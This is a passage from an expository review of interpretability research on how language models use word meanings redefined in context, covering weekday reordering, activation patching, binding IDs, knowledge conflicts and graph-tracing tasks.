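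Practice surely explains some of the gap, because phrases like "three days after Friday" are common. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a mechanism that may explain more of it. Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 into February. It does the same with days, using 28 neurons in layer 18 that also handle ordinary sums. This method depends on the numbers the model learned for each day, and a scrambled week makes those numbers useless. The model would have to find each day's new place in the list before it could add anything.

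Feucht and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about the phrase "the geometry the model uses", which is central to *Context Is King*. Llama's vectors for the days form a circle at the day word, but the model doesn't compute the answer by rotating along that circle. At the last token, the answer starts to emerge around layer 18, but probes couldn't reliably find a circle there until layers 22 to 25. Those layers are about three quarters of the way through Llama's 32, the same relative depth at which David and Fomin took their readings. A circle at that depth may be how a model represents an answer it has already computed.

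### Swapping one day for another

David and Fomin used activation patching to find out whether the answer depends on the vector at the day word. With the scrambled order from the start of the section, the test goes like this:

1. Run the model on the prompt with the new order, and save the vector at "Tuesday", the donor.
2. Run it on the same new order with the question "What is 1 step after Monday?", and at one layer put the saved vector in place of the one at "Monday".
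3. Let the model answer, and note which day it gives.

The question still contains "Monday", so a model unaffected by the swap would answer "Friday". A model that uses the swapped vector should answer with the day after Tuesday, which is Saturday under the new order and Wednesday under the ordinary one. The researchers then repeated the test with a prompt that stated the ordinary order.

The test covered all 42 ordered pairs of days, with two scrambles. Gemma 31B always answered with the donor's successor under the order stated in the prompt, whether that order was scrambled or ordinary (a rate of 1.00 in both cases). Its answers matched the donor's successor under the other order at about the chance rate of one in seven (0.14). Qwen 27B and Gemma 12B also reached 1.00 in both cases.

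Two controls support the result. In the wrong-slot control, the researchers wrote the donor vector one token away from the day word. This still changed the answer in roughly the first fifth of the layers, but no longer did by about 45 per cent of the depth, where the same vector at the day word still worked. So in the middle of the model, the answer depends on the contents of the vector at the day word. In the other control, they wrote a random vector of the same length at the day word. This produced the donor's successor at the chance rate of 0.14, so disturbing the model with a vector of that length doesn't explain the change in the answer.

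Smaller models departed from this pattern in different ways. In Qwen 4B, swaps worked 73 per cent of the time with a scrambled order and always with the ordinary one. In Gemma E2B, they worked 90 per cent of the time with a scrambled order and never with the ordinary one. It would be odd if such a small model had discarded the ordinary week. The swap may have come too late because, with a familiar order, the model had already copied information from the day word to later positions before the first layer that the researchers patched, a tenth of the way through the model.

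The same donor day led to Saturday after one prompt and Wednesday after the other. A fixed table of successors in the weights can't produce both answers. David and Fomin infer that the word's vector identifies the day and the context supplies the order that the model applies to it. They call this "a computation, not a lookup", but they reject only the retrieval of a stored answer from the weights. Everything they found is compatible with a later lookup, in which the model retrieves the new order from earlier in the prompt.

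The patch alone doesn't prove this reading, because the donor vector came from a prompt with the same day order as the one that received it. The vector saved at "Tuesday" might already have contained Saturday, the new next day, as well as Tuesday's identity. Patching Tuesday's vector from an ordinary-week prompt into a prompt with the redefined order would separate the two explanations. If the answer were still Saturday, the vector would be supplying only the day's identity, with the new order coming from elsewhere, but if it were Wednesday, the vector would include the day's successor. David and Fomin don't report such a test, so the case for later lookup depends on combining the patch with what they found at the day word.

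### What the day word itself contained

David and Fomin calculated both scores in Gemma 31B at several positions from the day word to the end of the sentence. The vectors still followed the ordinary order of the week at the day word and began to follow the imposed order only towards the end of the sentence.

The question comes after the redefinition, so attention heads at "Monday" could have read the new list and rewritten the word's vector. The one-way flow of information in a decoder therefore can't explain the delay. The vector still encoded the ordinary order, and this vector, or a similar one, determined the answer when the researchers moved it.

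The last token of the prompt might be a question mark or a marker that ends the user's message. Its vector starts from that token's embedding, so anything it holds about Monday arrived through attention, and there was no learned weekday meaning there for the context to remove. The weekly order could be missing at that position because attention copied little of it or because the new order outweighed it. By the strict definition, replacement has to happen in the word vector, and the measurements at the day word suggest that it doesn't.

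Work by Gupta and colleagues suggests why the ordinary weekly order can stay in a word's vector without doing any harm. In Llama 3.1 8B, they moved a day's vector around the weekly circle in equal steps at layer 2 and measured the effect on later layers. The effect was small near each of the seven days and large between them. This fits their view that the circle is seven separate states, and it makes the vector much like a label. The model can use a label to find an entry in a new list, whatever order the labels are arranged in.

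Even when a prompt redefines nothing, the choice of which token to measure can change a researcher's conclusion. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, patched four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters as they completed prompts such as "The capital of France is". In early and middle layers, replacing the vector at "France" with the one for another country changed the answer to that country's capital 90 to 100 per cent of the time, while patching the final token instead worked about 2 per cent of the time. In late layers, patching the final token worked 88 to 97 per cent of the time and patching the country's name worked 2 to 4 per cent of the time. Someone who patched only the final token would conclude that the model didn't distinguish one country from another until late in the network, although that information was available at the country's name from the earliest layers.

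Agarwal also found the separation between word and relation that the day-swap test implies. Copying a middle-layer vector from the end of a prompt about Japan's language into the prompt about France's capital usually produced "French". The vector carried the relation, which the model then applied to France. At the best layers this happened 79 to 86 per cent of the time, and the model answered "Japanese" at most 11 per cent of the time. The model had learned these relations in training, though, so the experiment shows only that a model can hold a word and a relation at separate positions, not that it does so for an order it has just read.

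### A place in the list

The closest evidence on relations stated in the prompt comes from *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou gave models lists of invented facts, such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear", and asked about one of them. In layers somewhat past the middle, the vector at the last token mostly encoded the relevant fact's position in the list and held much less information about the person's name.

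Zhou then moved vectors between different contexts, which the day-swap test had not done. Zhou copied the vector at the end of a question about the second fact in one list into a question about another list, with new names and foods. The model then tended to answer with the second fact in the new list, doing so in 81 per cent of cases in Qwen2.5 7B, 72 per cent in Gemma 3 4B and 51 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. When the two questions were about the same place in their lists, the copied vector led to those answers in 2, 14 and 6 per cent of cases. So the vector determined which place in the list the model used, and the model took the fact itself from the new list. In later layers the vector contained the answer itself, and copying it made the model give the beginning of the answer from the original list instead.

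The imposed order in *Context Is King* may instead reflect positions in a list. The vector at the end of a question about Monday may record that Monday is second on the list. Zhou found that such positions form a chain, with each one next to the one after it, which would look like the imposed order. The main argument against this reading is that a list has two ends, whereas the imposed ring brought the last day next to the first. But the vectors looked more like a list than a ring unless the prompt said that the last day led back to the first. David and Fomin found that in Gemma 31B, the distance between the last and first days was 2.09 times the usual distance between neighbours for a plain list, and 1.09 times when the prompt included that statement.

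The vectors must reflect more than place in the list, because they also followed depth in the trees, even after the researchers shuffled the statements. The prompts never stated that depth directly. Closing the ring also worked to some extent, with a ratio of 1.47, when the prompt described the link by position without naming the two days together. The vector at the end seems to collect whatever information the text gives about the day, including its place in the list.

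*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) reports similar evidence from a test with three boxes. Patching a vector right after the description of a swap affected only one box, while patching just before the answer had a stronger and more consistent effect across all three. The model seems to have computed most of the new arrangement just before answering rather than when it processed the swap.

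### Why the two weekday experiments disagree

Park and colleagues took their vectors from the day words, where they found the old circle and, more weakly, the new ring. David and Fomin also found the ordinary week at the day word, so the two studies largely agree about what a day word contains after the days are reordered.

The format of the earlier experiment may explain why the new ring appeared at the day words. The text there was only a series of days, and the model had to predict the next day at each one, so it needed the new neighbours at every day word. In "What is 1 step after Monday?", the model doesn't have to name a day until the question is over, so the new order is less useful at "Monday" itself.

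David and Fomin mention the difference in position and add that a stated rule may act differently from a set of examples. The models also differed, since the earlier result came from Llama 3.1 8B, which formed no usable version of the new order when David and Fomin tested it with a stated rule. Position looks like the most important factor, because the result changed with it within a single prompt and model. Confirming this would require running both tasks on one large model and measuring each at both positions.

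### Built anew or rearranged?

David and Fomin make the strong claim that when context conflicts with training, the stored structure "is overwritten on demand". Elsewhere they are more careful, and leave open whether the model builds the new arrangement from nothing or reconfigures one it already had. For "apple" and "river" there was no stored cycle to rearrange, so the model must have built one. For the days, they say their measurements can't distinguish the two possibilities. Their main conclusion is that the model uses the arrangement the context specifies, however that arrangement comes about.

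They also acknowledge that the patch moved whole vectors, so it shows at which word and depth the day's identity matters, but not which directions carry it. They didn't try to push a vector around the new ring to see whether the answer changed to match. For the cyclic concepts, each arrangement contained at most twelve average vectors, all from one late layer. They present the results as proof that the effect exists in these models, not as a general law.

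If a word's meaning is its role among other words, the conclusion about use matters a lot, because Friday comes after Monday for the purposes of the question and the old order has no visible influence on a one-step answer. The ordinary week at the day word matters more if meaning is stored content. Asking whether the model builds a new order or rearranges the old one also assumes that either would happen in the same place. The measurements by position suggest that the model may do neither at the day word, and may instead assemble the new order at later positions, from the list and an unchanged "Monday".

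## Where is the new meaning kept if the word vector keeps the old one?

When David and Fomin redefined the week, the vector at "Monday" still followed the ordinary calendar, yet the large models correctly named the next day in the new order. They must have used the new order without changing the vector at "Monday" to match it. Research on how models connect names with facts, learn from labelled examples and respond to false statements suggests several ways this could happen, most of which leave the word's learned meaning intact.

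### Tagging words that belong together

A text might say that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The model then has to connect each person with the right country, and its weights can't supply the connection because the text has only just made it. Researchers call this binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model gives each pair a tag, or binding ID, and adds it to the vectors of both members. For a name e and a country a in pair k, this gives

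name vector = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

country vector = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The f terms represent the words, and the b terms are tags that represent the pair. When asked where Bob lives, the model matches Bob's tag to Thailand's and answers "Bangkok".

If the tags are separate from the words, a researcher should be able to swap them without changing the words. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two countries' tags by averaging over 500 samples. They added it to the vectors at the first country and subtracted it from those at the second. LLaMA 30B, a model from 2023, then placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Its accuracy, judged by the original text, fell from at least 99 per cent to 3 per cent or less. Swapping the names' tags instead had the same effect, and swapping both sets at once brought accuracy back to at least 97 per cent. Random vectors of the same length had almost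 no effect.

The model still produced the right capital for whichever country it found, so the countries kept their identities throughout. The model therefore adds a small tag to the word vectors rather than a new meaning, and the vector for "Alice" doesn't have to contain anything about France. In this kind of binding, the model looks up the country later and uses the tag to find it.

The tags also work across tasks. With three pairs of names and countries, tags estimated from a task about fruit gave 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 88 per cent for tags estimated from the names and countries themselves and 33 per cent for guessing. But Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism, so it doesn't always use binding IDs.

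### A letter that means a mouse

Goworek and Dubossarsky tested redefinitions like this one: "In this text, 'letter' means mouse and 'kettle' means river. Is a letter alive?" A model could use binding IDs to answer as follows.

1. It adds one tag to the vectors at "letter" and "mouse", and another to those at "kettle" and "river".
2. The "letter" in the question starts from its ordinary embedding. An attention head finds the earlier "letter" and copies its tag.
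3. At the end of the question, a head uses the tag to find "mouse".
4. The head copies information about mice to the final position, and the model answers "yes".

The vector at "letter" can keep its association with envelopes and doesn't have to represent an animal. If someone swapped the tags at "mouse" and "river", the answer should change to "no", even though all four words would keep their own content.

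This is an extrapolation, because the names in Feng and Steinhardt's tests had no strong meanings of their own that could interfere. Nothing a model has learned about the name "Alice" conflicts with linking it to France, but it has learned that letters aren't alive. An intervention in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) would suit a test with real redefinitions. It changes the tag only where the question asks about a word, by subtracting the average vector for questions about one pair and adding the average for the other. The averages come from a sample that doesn't include the tested words.

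### Three ways to find the partner

Matching by tag works well with two or three pairs, but a document might redefine twenty words. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested longer lists in *Mixing Mechanisms* and found that models combine three kinds of information to retrieve a word's partner.

The researchers separated these with activation patching. In their example, the first prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, followed by a question about what Tim loves. The second pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, followed by a question about what Ann loves. The researchers copied the vector at the last token of the second prompt into the first, just before the model retrieves an answer. The model's new answer shows what the vector contained.

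| Information in the copied vector | Resulting answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Positional: "the second pair" | jam | Joe's jam comes second in the first prompt |
| Lexical: "the partner of Ann" | ale | Ann loves ale in the first prompt |
| Reflexive: a pointer to "pie" | pie | "pie" also appears in the first prompt |

With 20 groups of words, Gemma 2 2B relied almost entirely on position for the first and last groups. In the middle of the list, position accounted for only about 20 per cent of its answers, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups. This may be because a model confuses tags that lie close together, as Feng and Steinhardt had found. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) reports that this model has the same weakness in the middle of lists.

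Lexical and reflexive information made up for much of the loss, and word order determined which of them the model used. In "'letter' means mouse", "mouse" comes second, so its vector can include lexical information about "letter". When "letter" appears again, the model can use that information to find "mouse" directly. In "a mouse is called a 'letter'", "mouse" comes first, so its vector can't include information about "letter". Instead, the vector at "letter" can hold a reflexive pointer back to "mouse", which the model retrieves and then follows.

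There is good evidence that the "pointer" is a means of finding the answer in the text later, rather than the answer already retrieved. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this with a second prompt whose answer, "cod", didn't appear in the first. Copying the vector from the second prompt into the first before retrieval didn't make the model output "cod", but copying it one layer later did. A pointer copied before retrieval would fail in this way, because the word it points to is missing from the first prompt.

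The researchers combined the three kinds of information in one formula, which gives each candidate i a score:

score(i) = positional curve centred on i_P + lexical bonus if i = i_L + reflexive bonus if i = i_R

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that each kind of information picks out. The curve is bell-shaped and widens in the middle of the list. The weights come from fitting the formula to the model's outputs. The predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to Gemma's, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that put all the probability on the position scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every candidate as equally likely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same general mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

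When the researchers put more filler text between the groups, lexical information had less influence and the blurrier positional information had more. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports a related limit for questions about a passage far back in a document. If the question repeats the passage's key word, Mistral 7B answers correctly about nine times in ten from 32,000 tokens away, and Llama 3.1 70B does so from 128,000. If the question describes the same thing in other words, the models do as well at 1,000 tokens but almost always fail at the longer distances. A model could therefore find a definition on the first page of a long document when asked about a "letter", but might not when asked about "the creature with the tail".

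Models tend not to do such work until a question requires it, as the earlier test with swapped boxes suggested. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) suggests this may be because pretraining does little to encourage models to learn information that the current task doesn't need.

### Folding examples into their labels

Labelled examples don't state a definition that the model could look up, so the information has to accumulate somewhere else. According to *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026), Wang and colleagues had identified label words in 2023 as places where it gathers. Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, worked out a more detailed account, mainly in Llama 3 70B. For a prompt that classifies film reviews, it has three steps:

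1. The model summarises each review in the vector at the token just before its label, such as the colon in "Label:".
2. Attention copies this summary into the vector at the label, where it joins the label's own meaning.
3. At the colon after the new review, other heads look for labels whose added summaries resemble that review, and copy information from them.

The last two steps form an induction circuit that matches whole reviews instead of repeated words.

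To see what a label's vector contains, Cho and colleagues trained one simple classifier on the colons' vectors and another on the labels' vectors. The colon classifier also worked on the label vectors, so those vectors contained the summary too. The label classifier could still identify the label word, even when the researchers had attached the wrong label to a review. Since both kinds of information can be read from one vector, the summary was added to the label word's information without replacing it.

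Adding context to a word's vector could explain how a model follows flipped labels, as in the experiments by Wei and colleagues. After a favourable review labelled "negative", the vector at "negative" would hold the word's usual meaning plus a summary of the review. A new favourable review would resemble that summary, so an attention head would find the label and copy "negative" to the output. The model could then give the flipped answer while "negative" kept its usual meaning.

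Wrong labels did weaken the summaries. The colon classifier became less accurate on labels that clashed with their reviews and more accurate on labels that fitted. Attention copied about equally in both cases, so Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to overlap between the label's directions and the review's. An unfavourable component from the word "negative" would partly cancel a favourable one from the review. They suggest that larger models have more room to keep these directions separate, which would help explain why flipped labels affect those models more. They inferred this from the measurements and didn't test it by changing the overlap.

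Cho and colleagues also blocked the attention links for each step in Llama 3 8B. Without blocking, the model scored an average of 68.6 per cent with four examples and 50.7 per cent with none.

| Attention link blocked in every layer | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| From the example reviews to their colons | 30.6 |
| From the new review to its colon | 28.4 |
| From the examples' colons to their labels | 3.4 |
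| From the examples' labels to the final colon | 10.2 |

Blocking the same number of random links caused a loss of at most about 2 points in these conditions. But merging, the step that most concerns word meaning, accounts for only 3.4 of the 18 points that the examples contribute. When the link from the colon was missing, information from the reviews' words may have reached the labels directly. Cho and colleagues say that their circuit dominates and that other routes operate alongside it. For merging, the table supports the weaker conclusion that it happens but that the model can mostly do without this particular version of it.

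### When stored and prompted answers compete

So far the text has conflicted little with what the model learned in training. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) created a direct conflict with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, favoured the prompted answer ("Google") over the stored one ("Apple") in 96 per cent of 10,000 prompts.

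The researchers used the logit lens at the end of the prompt to measure how much each attention head raised or lowered the scores of the two answers. Some heads attended to "Google" and raised its score. Two heads that favoured the stored answer, "Apple", also attended to "Google", but they lowered its score and did little to raise the score of "Apple".

Simple arithmetic shows how this can decide the output. Suppose "Apple" has a score of 5, copying heads give "Google" 8, and the suppressing heads subtract 1. "Google" wins by 7 to 5. If the suppression becomes five times as strong, "Google" drops to 3 and "Apple" wins, though its own score hasn't changed. Ortu and colleagues made this change in GPT-2 by multiplying the two heads' attention to the prompted answer by five. GPT-2 then gave the stored answer 50 per cent of the time, up from 4 per cent.

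The prompted answer had stayed at its own position until attention heads read it from there, which is later lookup. The false statement hadn't erased the stored answer, which could still become the output when the prompted answer was weakened. There were even signs of the stored answer at the second "iPhone", where GPT-2's first feed-forward block roughly doubled the true answer's average score, from 0.9 to 1.93, just after the text had named a different company. We would expect this if the block adds learned associations regardless of a redefinition.

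The evidence from the subject position is weaker than it looks. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the study and found that over half the prompts were about cars or computers, where product names often begin with the company's name. The subject "Nintendo DS Lite", for example, already contains the answer, "Nintendo". For arts and entertainment prompts, where the subject rarely contains the answer, neither answer scored highly at the subject position.

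They confirmed the competition in GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B after correcting the dataset, but it had little to do with the models understanding the word "Redefine". When they replaced it with "Fact Check", GPT-2 repeated the false answer slightly more often. When they turned the unfinished sentence into a question, the stored answer won in 49.8 per cent of cases, up from 5 per cent. Much of the original effect therefore came from the model repeating a sentence it had just seen.

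In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, too, Dotsinski and colleagues found no small group of specialised heads that controlled the outcome. They switched off the main copying head and, separately, strengthened the two heads that most favoured the stored answer, but these changes raised the share of stored answers only from 15 to 22 per cent. Either control is spread across more heads in Llama or the logit lens failed to find the right ones.

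Another early account, *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024), divided heads into "memory heads" and "context heads" and steered models by removing one kind or the other. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the same head can do both jobs. They gave Gemma 2B a prompt containing a single false sentence, removed heads one at a time, and picked the four whose removal most increased the probability of the prompted answer. When a coherent paragraph supported the false claim instead, removing two of those four made the prompted answer less likely.

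The effects of removing individual heads also didn't add up. With a coherent false paragraph in the prompt, the stored answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the most helpful head raised this to 0.12 and removing three raised it to 0.24, but removing ten brought it back down to 0.14. Changing one head alters the input to later ones, which may then behave differently. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by running the model twice. They saved the outputs of a few reliable heads in the first run and added scaled copies in the second. This almost completely reversed the preference for the prompted answer, even with coherent paragraphs. So a stored answer may still be recoverable after a persuasive text has driven its probability close to zero.

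Whether a model gives its stored answer or the one in the prompt depends heavily on details of the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) compared 31 models on false statements about capitals, authors, companies and other subjects. Larger models gave the stored answer more often overall (a rank correlation of 0.53 with size). As with the redefined constants, part of this trend arises because small models never had the knowledge. In the books test, no GPT-2 model could name the authors even without a conflicting statement in the prompt. Rewording the question could change how often one model gave the stored answer by as much as 95 percentage points. A coherent passage supporting the false statement made every model more likely to give the prompted answer.

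Unrelated text can also affect whether a model gives the stored answer or the prompted one. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which irrelevant passages led models to disregard a stored answer in over 60 per cent of cases. Fouilhé and colleagues found that unrelated prose helped the prompted answer in some models and hurt it in others. These results are another reason to compare a redefinition with neutral text of the same length.

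In the models Fouilhé and colleagues examined with the logit lens, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. This fits the idea that the answers compete in late layers at the final position, although the lens could miss an earlier difference. All these studies concern facts, not definitions. Context can lead a model to answer that Google developed the iPhone without changing what "iPhone" refers to, so the results are only indirect evidence about the "letter" example, where the text changes what the word refers to.

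### Symbols with no meaning of their own

If a word had no pretrained meaning, the context would have no old meaning to overwrite. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) studied this limiting case in *In-Context Algebra* by training small transformers from scratch on lists of equations from finite groups. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements into another element of the set. One element (the identity) leaves every other unchanged, and every element has an inverse.

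In each text, the letters stood for randomly assigned group elements, so a letter's meaning lasted only until the end of that text. For example, a text might contain "aa = c" and "ab = a" and then ask for "ac =". If the group has just these three elements, the answer is b, because combining a with different elements gives different results, and c and a are already the results of aa and ab. The second equation also shows that b is the identity in this text, but in the next text the identity might be c.

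The main model had four layers, and each text it processed contained 200 equations written with 16 letters. Todd and colleagues built test sets that a model could solve using a particular method, and they ruled out easier methods where necessary.

| What the text makes possible | Accuracy, 50 equations | Accuracy, 100 equations |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the same equation | 100% | 100% |
| Copying the reversed equation (ba for ab) | 98% | 99% |
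| Recognising the identity | 99% | 100% |
| Ruling out answers already used | 97% | 92% |
| Chaining equations by associativity | 60% | 57% |

The model was also almost perfect on eight-element groups it had never seen in training, so it had learned ways of using equations, not just the tables of particular groups.

A single head in the last layer did most of the copying. Todd and colleagues took its output from a text that contained the needed equation and patched it into a text where copying was impossible. This raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head had an effect above 0.08. When the researchers planted the same equation with a wrong answer, the head promoted the wrong answer too.

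For equations with the identity, one head raised the scores of both letters in the question. The copying head then lowered the score of whichever letter the text had shown to be the identity. In "cb =", where b is the identity, this left c with the higher score. As in GPT-2, lowering the wrong answer's score was enough for the right answer to score highest.

The model ruled out answers by combining the set of letters that belong to the same group with the set that earlier equations exclude. Todd and colleagues trained a 16-dimensional subspace to isolate the first set. Patching only that subspace produced the predicted answer 99.8 per cent of the time. A similar subspace worked for the excluded letters. Optimising a subspace for this result makes success easier, but probes trained on the first subspace could also be used to identify which letters belonged to the group.

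The copying experiment shows later lookup without replacement. The model fetches the answer from an earlier equation when it needs it, and it can't be replacing an old meaning because a letter has no lasting meaning.

*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) studies meaningless symbols for a similar reason. If an example maps "twice x" to "x x", a model may continue the pattern by using the English meaning of "twice". If the example maps "thrice x" to "x x", the model has to go against the English meaning of "thrice" to follow it. Smolensky and colleagues designed a modified transformer by hand that fills in such templates whatever the symbols normally mean. Their design proves that this kind of network can do so, but not that trained language models work the same way.

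Pretrained models may well work differently, because words in ordinary text usually keep their meanings. "Letter" usually has something to do with writing or the alphabet, so storing that in the word's embedding and the model's weights improves prediction in nearly every document that contains it. In the algebra task, a fixed meaning for "a" would never help. Earlier models that learned arithmetic with fixed symbols developed periodic, circle-like representations of numbers, which Todd and colleagues didn't find in their models.

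A pretrained model can still treat words as symbols when it binds or copies them, but it does so while also carrying what it has learned about those words. Todd and colleagues leave open when a model uses one strategy rather than the other. Researchers could test this by training Todd and colleagues' transformer on letters that keep the same meaning in most texts and change it in a few, then varying the proportion of texts in which the meaning changes.

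## Can the model use a meaning it has picked up from context?

A researcher may find a new meaning in a model's vectors even though the model can do very little with it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, by Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, calls a representation *inert* if a researcher can decode it but the model doesn't use it, and *deployable* in a given text if it helps cause the model's response there. A representation is *flexibly deployable* if the model can also use it outside the task it was formed for. For example, a model that has read about the phone company called strawberry might continue the story correctly but fail to use the new meaning to answer a new kind of question.

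### Continuing a walk and answering a question about it

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues returned to graph tracing, in which a model reads a long walk through a layout of familiar words and its vectors for those words come to match the layout. The layouts were grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. They tested Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. For each model and layout, they chose the text length at which distances between the vectors best matched distances in the layout.

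The models had to name a valid next word in two prompt formats. In the prefilled format, the walk appeared in the model's own reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the instruction format, the walk appeared in the user's message along with a request for the next word, and several formatting tokens separated the end of the walk from the answer. Across 1,000 arrangements of the words, the models reliably named a valid next word in the prefilled format but struggled in the instruction format.

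Worse vectors can't explain this gap, because the layout was about equally clear in both formats. Any small difference in Dirichlet energy or in the match between distances favoured the instruction format. Longer walks didn't help. The researchers conclude that the model makes little use of the layout it has learned.

Induction circuits could also explain the gap. In the prefilled format, the current word is the last word of the walk, so the model only has to copy what followed that word earlier. In the instruction format, the current token is part of the formatting, so the model first has to retrieve the last word of the walk. We would therefore expect the same gap if models continue walks by copying and the layout is only a by-product, as Arditi argued. The map might exist only in the researchers' averages, so the models may have no map to use. The experiment can't separate these explanations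 because it compared answers without intervening on the vectors.

### Moves on the grid

In the second task, the prompt gave a walk followed by pairs of words related by a rule, such as "two steps down", and the model had to complete a new pair. If one column of the grid reads "apple", "bird", "milk", "sand", then "apple" is paired with "milk", and "bird" should be paired with "sand". Rotating or reflecting a square grid leaves every word with the same neighbours, so a walk can't show which way is down. The model has to get the direction from the example pairs.

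For a one-step rule, a model can do fairly well without working out the direction. The right answer is always a neighbour, so the model can pick any word that it has seen next to the one in the question. On a line of 16 words, 15 words have another word one step down. One of them is at the end of the line and has a single neighbour, and the other 14 have two each. Picking a neighbour at random would score

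(1 + 14 × ½) / 15 = 53.3 per cent

On the 16-word grid, 12 words have another word below them. Two of these have two neighbours, six have three and four have four, which gives

(2 × ½ + 6 × ⅓ + 4 × ¼) / 12 = 33.3 per cent

The figures for the 25-word line and grid are 52.1 and 31.2 per cent.

The open models scored about 40 per cent on the 16-word grid under both the one-step and the two-step rule. For one step, this is only slightly better than guessing a neighbour. For two steps, the models could have used a different shortcut. The six example pairs in the prompt take their first words from the top two rows and their second words from the bottom two, so they use 12 of the 16 words. Apart from the word in the question, only three remain, and one of them is the answer. A model that picked one of these three at random would be right 33 per cent of the time, so a score of 40 per cent is weak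 evidence that the models could work out the move.

The researchers considered whether the models had simply failed to infer the rule. When the prompt stated the coordinates of every word, accuracy rose substantially, and some models exceeded 75 per cent on the 16-word grid. Trouble inferring the rule can therefore explain only part of the failure.

They also compared the vectors for the same words in the walk and in the example pairs. The layout was less clear in the pairs, which they take as a sign that the models weren't applying it there. But if the layout comes from attention heads that copy the preceding word, it should fade in the pairs even if the models were applying it, because in a pair like "apple", "milk", the word before "milk" isn't one of its neighbours.

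### Reasoning models from 2025

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can reason in writing before they answer. Some of them did much better than the open models on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models were almost perfect when the prompt described the layout, which shows they could infer the rule.

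When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, the Gemini models usually mentioned a grid of the right size. The test was lenient, because a description counted as correct even if it put every word in the wrong place. The models answered better, but still not perfectly, when they were told the size of the grid and that the pairs linked positions on it.

Written reasoning had mixed effects. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning often lowered its accuracy, but turning reasoning off in Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes raised accuracy a lot, especially when the model had to name the next word on a line. The researchers speculate that faulty written reasoning may have displaced usable information in the vectors.

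A model could in principle solve the grid task in writing by listing each word's neighbours and working inwards from the corners, which have only two neighbours each. The failures therefore don't show a fixed limit on reasoning models. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do this kind of step-by-step work much better.

### Worked examples from other grids

Open models can get better at the moves without forming a clearer layout. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues put up to 32 complete demonstrations before the test question. Each demonstration had its own arrangement of fruit names, a walk among them and solved moves. They tested nine models, including versions of the newer Gemma 4 and Ministral 3.

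In the main experiments, demonstrations raised accuracy for all three Qwen3 models on all five layouts. They helped even when their layouts differed in shape from the one in the question. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues had tried something similar without success, but used only three demonstrations, all with the same words in the same places.

The layout in the test walk was equally readable with and without demonstrations, but the demonstrations moved it to different directions in the vectors. A probe trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them. The researchers suggest that the model can read the layout more easily from the new directions. The words in the solved moves also came to fit the layout better, and in the middle and later layers, the last token attended relatively more to the walk and less to the solved moves.

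Matsutani and colleagues then erased the directions their probe used to read the layout. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions, matching the size of the change. Erasing the layout did more harm than the control, and the difference was larger when the prompt included demonstrations. They conclude that demonstrations make the model use the layout more, though still only partially.

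This is better evidence than a change in accuracy, but the control only rules out general damage. The erased directions may also help the model tell the fruits apart, and losing that help would matter more once the model can do the task, whatever method it uses. The researchers acknowledge that some of the improvement comes from shortcuts such as eliminating words already used.

### Cases in which the structure affects the answer

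Other experiments have found structured information that clearly affects what a model writes. Kowalyshyn and colleagues compared walks on a grid with walks on a ring. They averaged the vectors at the ends of many walks of each kind and subtracted the ring average from the grid average. Adding five times this difference at the end of a new ring walk moved the predictions 45 per cent of the way towards those for a grid, while random vectors of the same length moved them about 2 per cent. However, the added vector had much less effect on the scores of particular neighbours that were missing from the text. The model only had to continue the walk, so the result is compatible with its failure on other tasks.

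Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, studied a reverse dictionary task, in which the model sees some examples, then reads a description such as "dried grape" and has to supply "raisin". Llama 3.1 70B was right 75 per cent of the time after one example and 88 per cent after 24. At the last token of the prompt, the researchers found a subspace of about 1,180 dimensions, out of 8,192, that described the differences between concepts consistently from the middle layers onwards.

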